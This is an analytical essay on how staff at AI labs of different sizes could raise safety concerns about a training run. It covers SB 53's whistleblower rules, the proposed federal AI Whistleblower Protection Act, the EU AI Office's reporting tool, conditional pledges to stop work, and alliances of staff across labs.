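The whistleblower protections in earlier drafts of California's AI safety bill covered contractors, board members and all employees. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that lawmakers narrowed the coverage in the first days of September 2025, shortly before the bill became law.

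Nobody knows yet how many employees SB 53 covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only part of a safety team. The broad reading would favor staff at a small lab, where most people probably have some security duties. If the narrow reading covered 5% of staff, a lab of 4,000 would have 200 covered employees and a lab of 40 would have two.

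An anonymous reporting channel is close to useless if a lab has only two covered employees. The institute warns that companies can probably identify anonymous reporters if only covered employees may use the channel, and notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify them. A lab that left its safety work to AI systems might also argue that it had no covered employees.

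Covered employees can report such a danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate it. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, so the law is of limited use to staff who deal with them.

A federal bill would go further. Senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026), it would let workers take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and a worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back and receive twice her lost pay. The bill was still in committee in June 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says that 22 groups back it, and that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements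 discourages people from coming forward.

The AI Office, which enforces parts of the EU's AI Act, runs the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Anyone with a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose AI models can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the EU Whistleblower Directive's ban on retaliation has covered reports of AI Act breaches only since 2 August 2026. An American employee could probably use the tool, but the Directive is unlikely to protect her job in California.

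Even if the AI Office never names the person who reported a lab, its questions to the lab could reveal who it was, just as the details of an anonymous report can.

### What the remedies are worth and when they arrive

Both the Directive and SB 53 make retaliation easier to prove. Under the Directive, once an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove it had a good reason unrelated to the report. Under SB 53, she must first show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

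Employees at a small lab may find it easier to prove that they were dismissed for reporting a concern. At a lab of 4,000, leaders can plausibly claim that the manager who dismissed an employee knew nothing about her report. Few judges would believe that at a lab of 40. But while a lab is shrinking from 4,000 people to 40, its leaders can attribute almost any dismissal to the job cuts.

It is less clear what an employee could win in California. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's advice to employers, says that covered employees can claim damages for any harm. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the law provides no compensatory or punitive damages and that lawsuits will be long and expensive. SB 53 itself mentions legal fees and court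 orders, and leaves remedies under other laws available. The Institute for Law & AI puts the state's fine for retaliation at no more than $10,000, a trivial sum for a lab that raises billions.

Most of this would come too late to affect a particular training run. Suppose the run starts in three weeks and takes 90 days. If an employee reports it to the AI Office today and gets a response after three months, the run will be more than three-quarters complete. In exceptional cases the response can take six months.

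A temporary court order is faster. A California court can issue one if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and it must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees. The order could get the employee her job back while the case continued, but it wouldn't stop the run.

### Signatures that stay secret until enough people sign

A conditional pledge is a promise to act that becomes binding or public only once enough other people have made it. Crowdfunding sites often work this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target.

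At a lab of 41, an organiser could write a pledge to stop work on the run if at least 21 employees sign within a week. Employees would sign by contacting a trusted person outside the company, such as a lawyer. The lawyer would check that each signer worked there, and would tell nobody who had signed or how many. If enough people signed in time, she would publish all the names at once and the signers would stop work together. Otherwise she would destroy the list.

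A conditional pledge lets employees commit to refusing without anyone having to go first. Suppose each of the 41 employees would refuse only if at least 20 others did. In Granovetter's model, they would all wait for one another and nobody would refuse. With a conditional pledge, all 41 could sign on the first day, because each signer would be bound to refuse only if at least 20 others had signed too.

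In the earlier calculation for this lab, joining a refusal was worth about $125,000 to an engineer, but her expected loss from dismissal was about $286,000. The pledge roughly halves that loss, to about $145,000, because the leaders learn her name only if the threshold is met. The loss is still slightly larger than the gain. But the signers could pledge to stay out until the leaders promised not to punish anyone. If she trusted that promise, signing would carry very little risk.

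These figures assume that the leaders cannot guess who signed. Suppose the pledge fails and the leaders of a 40-person lab hear about it. Twelve employees have openly criticised the run, and the leaders estimate that 80% of them signed, compared with 10% of everyone else. If they dismiss one of the 12, they have an 80% chance of punishing a signer, even without seeing the list. The leaders of a 4,000-person lab could also dismiss 12 known critics, but if 10% of the other employees signed, about 400 signers would remain hidden.

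The leaders can also ask staff whether they have signed. Ten-minute interviews would take less than seven hours with 40 people and about 670 hours with 4,000. To make it easier for staff to lie, the lawyer should give no receipts, so that nobody can prove whether they signed. At a small lab, she should also keep the running total secret. If two colleagues had a long lunch and the total rose from eight to nine an hour later, the leaders might guess why. A large lab's organisers could publish the total more safely and use it to encourage others to sign.

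Leaders might even ask loyal employees to sign in bad faith. If five did, the lawyer would publish the list when only 16 people meant to refuse. At a lab of 4,000 with a majority threshold, the leaders would need hundreds of loyal signers for the same effect, and one of them would probably reveal the plan.

Conditional pledges therefore work less well as a staff shrinks. A small staff also needs them less, because 21 colleagues who trust one another can make the same agreement in person. At a small lab, pledges are most useful when people do not yet know whom they can trust.

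### Allies at other labs

Staff at a small lab could make up for their small numbers by joining with staff elsewhere. If 20 people at each of ten labs act together, the 200 of them can split a $500,000 legal bill at $2,500 each, instead of the $25,000 each that 20 people would owe. Journalists are also more likely to take notice. An anonymous public warning becomes safer too, if it doesn't reveal which lab the author works for. With 40 staff at each lab, there are 400 possible authors, and identifying the right one would take about nine clues of the kind described earlier, instead of five or six.

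The alliance reduces the risk of dismissal much less, because each employer still faces only 20 participants. If every lab dismissed three of its participants, each person would have a 15% chance of losing her job, the same as if her lab's staff had acted alone.

Allied staff could threaten to stop work if any lab retaliated, but this might backfire. If one lab dismissed three people and the 180 participants at the other nine labs went on strike, they would slow down that lab's competitors.

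A fund to compensate dismissed employees would help more, and could protect people against one aggressive employer but not against all ten at once. If one lab dismissed three participants who each lost $9 million in share awards, the other 197 could compensate them in full for about $137,000 each. If all ten labs dismissed three people, the remaining 170 would have to pay about $1.6 million each, or $270 million in total.

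Allies could also refuse to take the jobs of dismissed staff. Researchers at rival labs are probably the best replacements available, so their refusal could seriously hurt a lab that depended on its specialists. It would make little difference to a lab that planned to replace its specialists with AI.

American labour law permits some of this cooperation. The National Labor Relations Act does not limit the term "employee" to the staff of one company, so people can support workers elsewhere without losing their status as employees under the Act. But it bars labour organisations from using strikes to make one company stop doing business with another. A union at a cloud computing company, for example, couldn't call a strike to make the company stop serving a lab. The Act defines a labour organisation broadly enough that an informal committee of employees might count as one.

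Leaders may suspect that employees who contact staff at other labs are sharing secrets. Employees could discuss their demands without discussing their models, but at a lab of 40 people almost everyone may know something confidential. A union with members at several labs could pass messages between them, so fewer employees would have to contact a competitor's staff directly.

An alliance may help most by weakening the leaders' argument that a rival will train the model if they don't. If staff at every leading lab make the same demand, each lab can agree to it without falling behind. The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" hoped governments would make something similar possible. But this works only if nearly every lab agrees. If there were ten labs and staff at each had an independent 80% chance of success, they would succeed at all ten only about 11% of the time.

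Staff at each of the ten labs could pledge to stop work only once staff at the other nine had made the same pledge. But the most automated lab could probably carry on even if its whole staff stopped work, and it may be the competitor that the other labs' leaders fear most.

As labs shrink, their staffs need allies at other labs more but have fewer potential ones, because ten labs of 40 employ 400 people while ten labs of 4,000 employ 40,000. A few hundred people across ten labs could still get to know one another.
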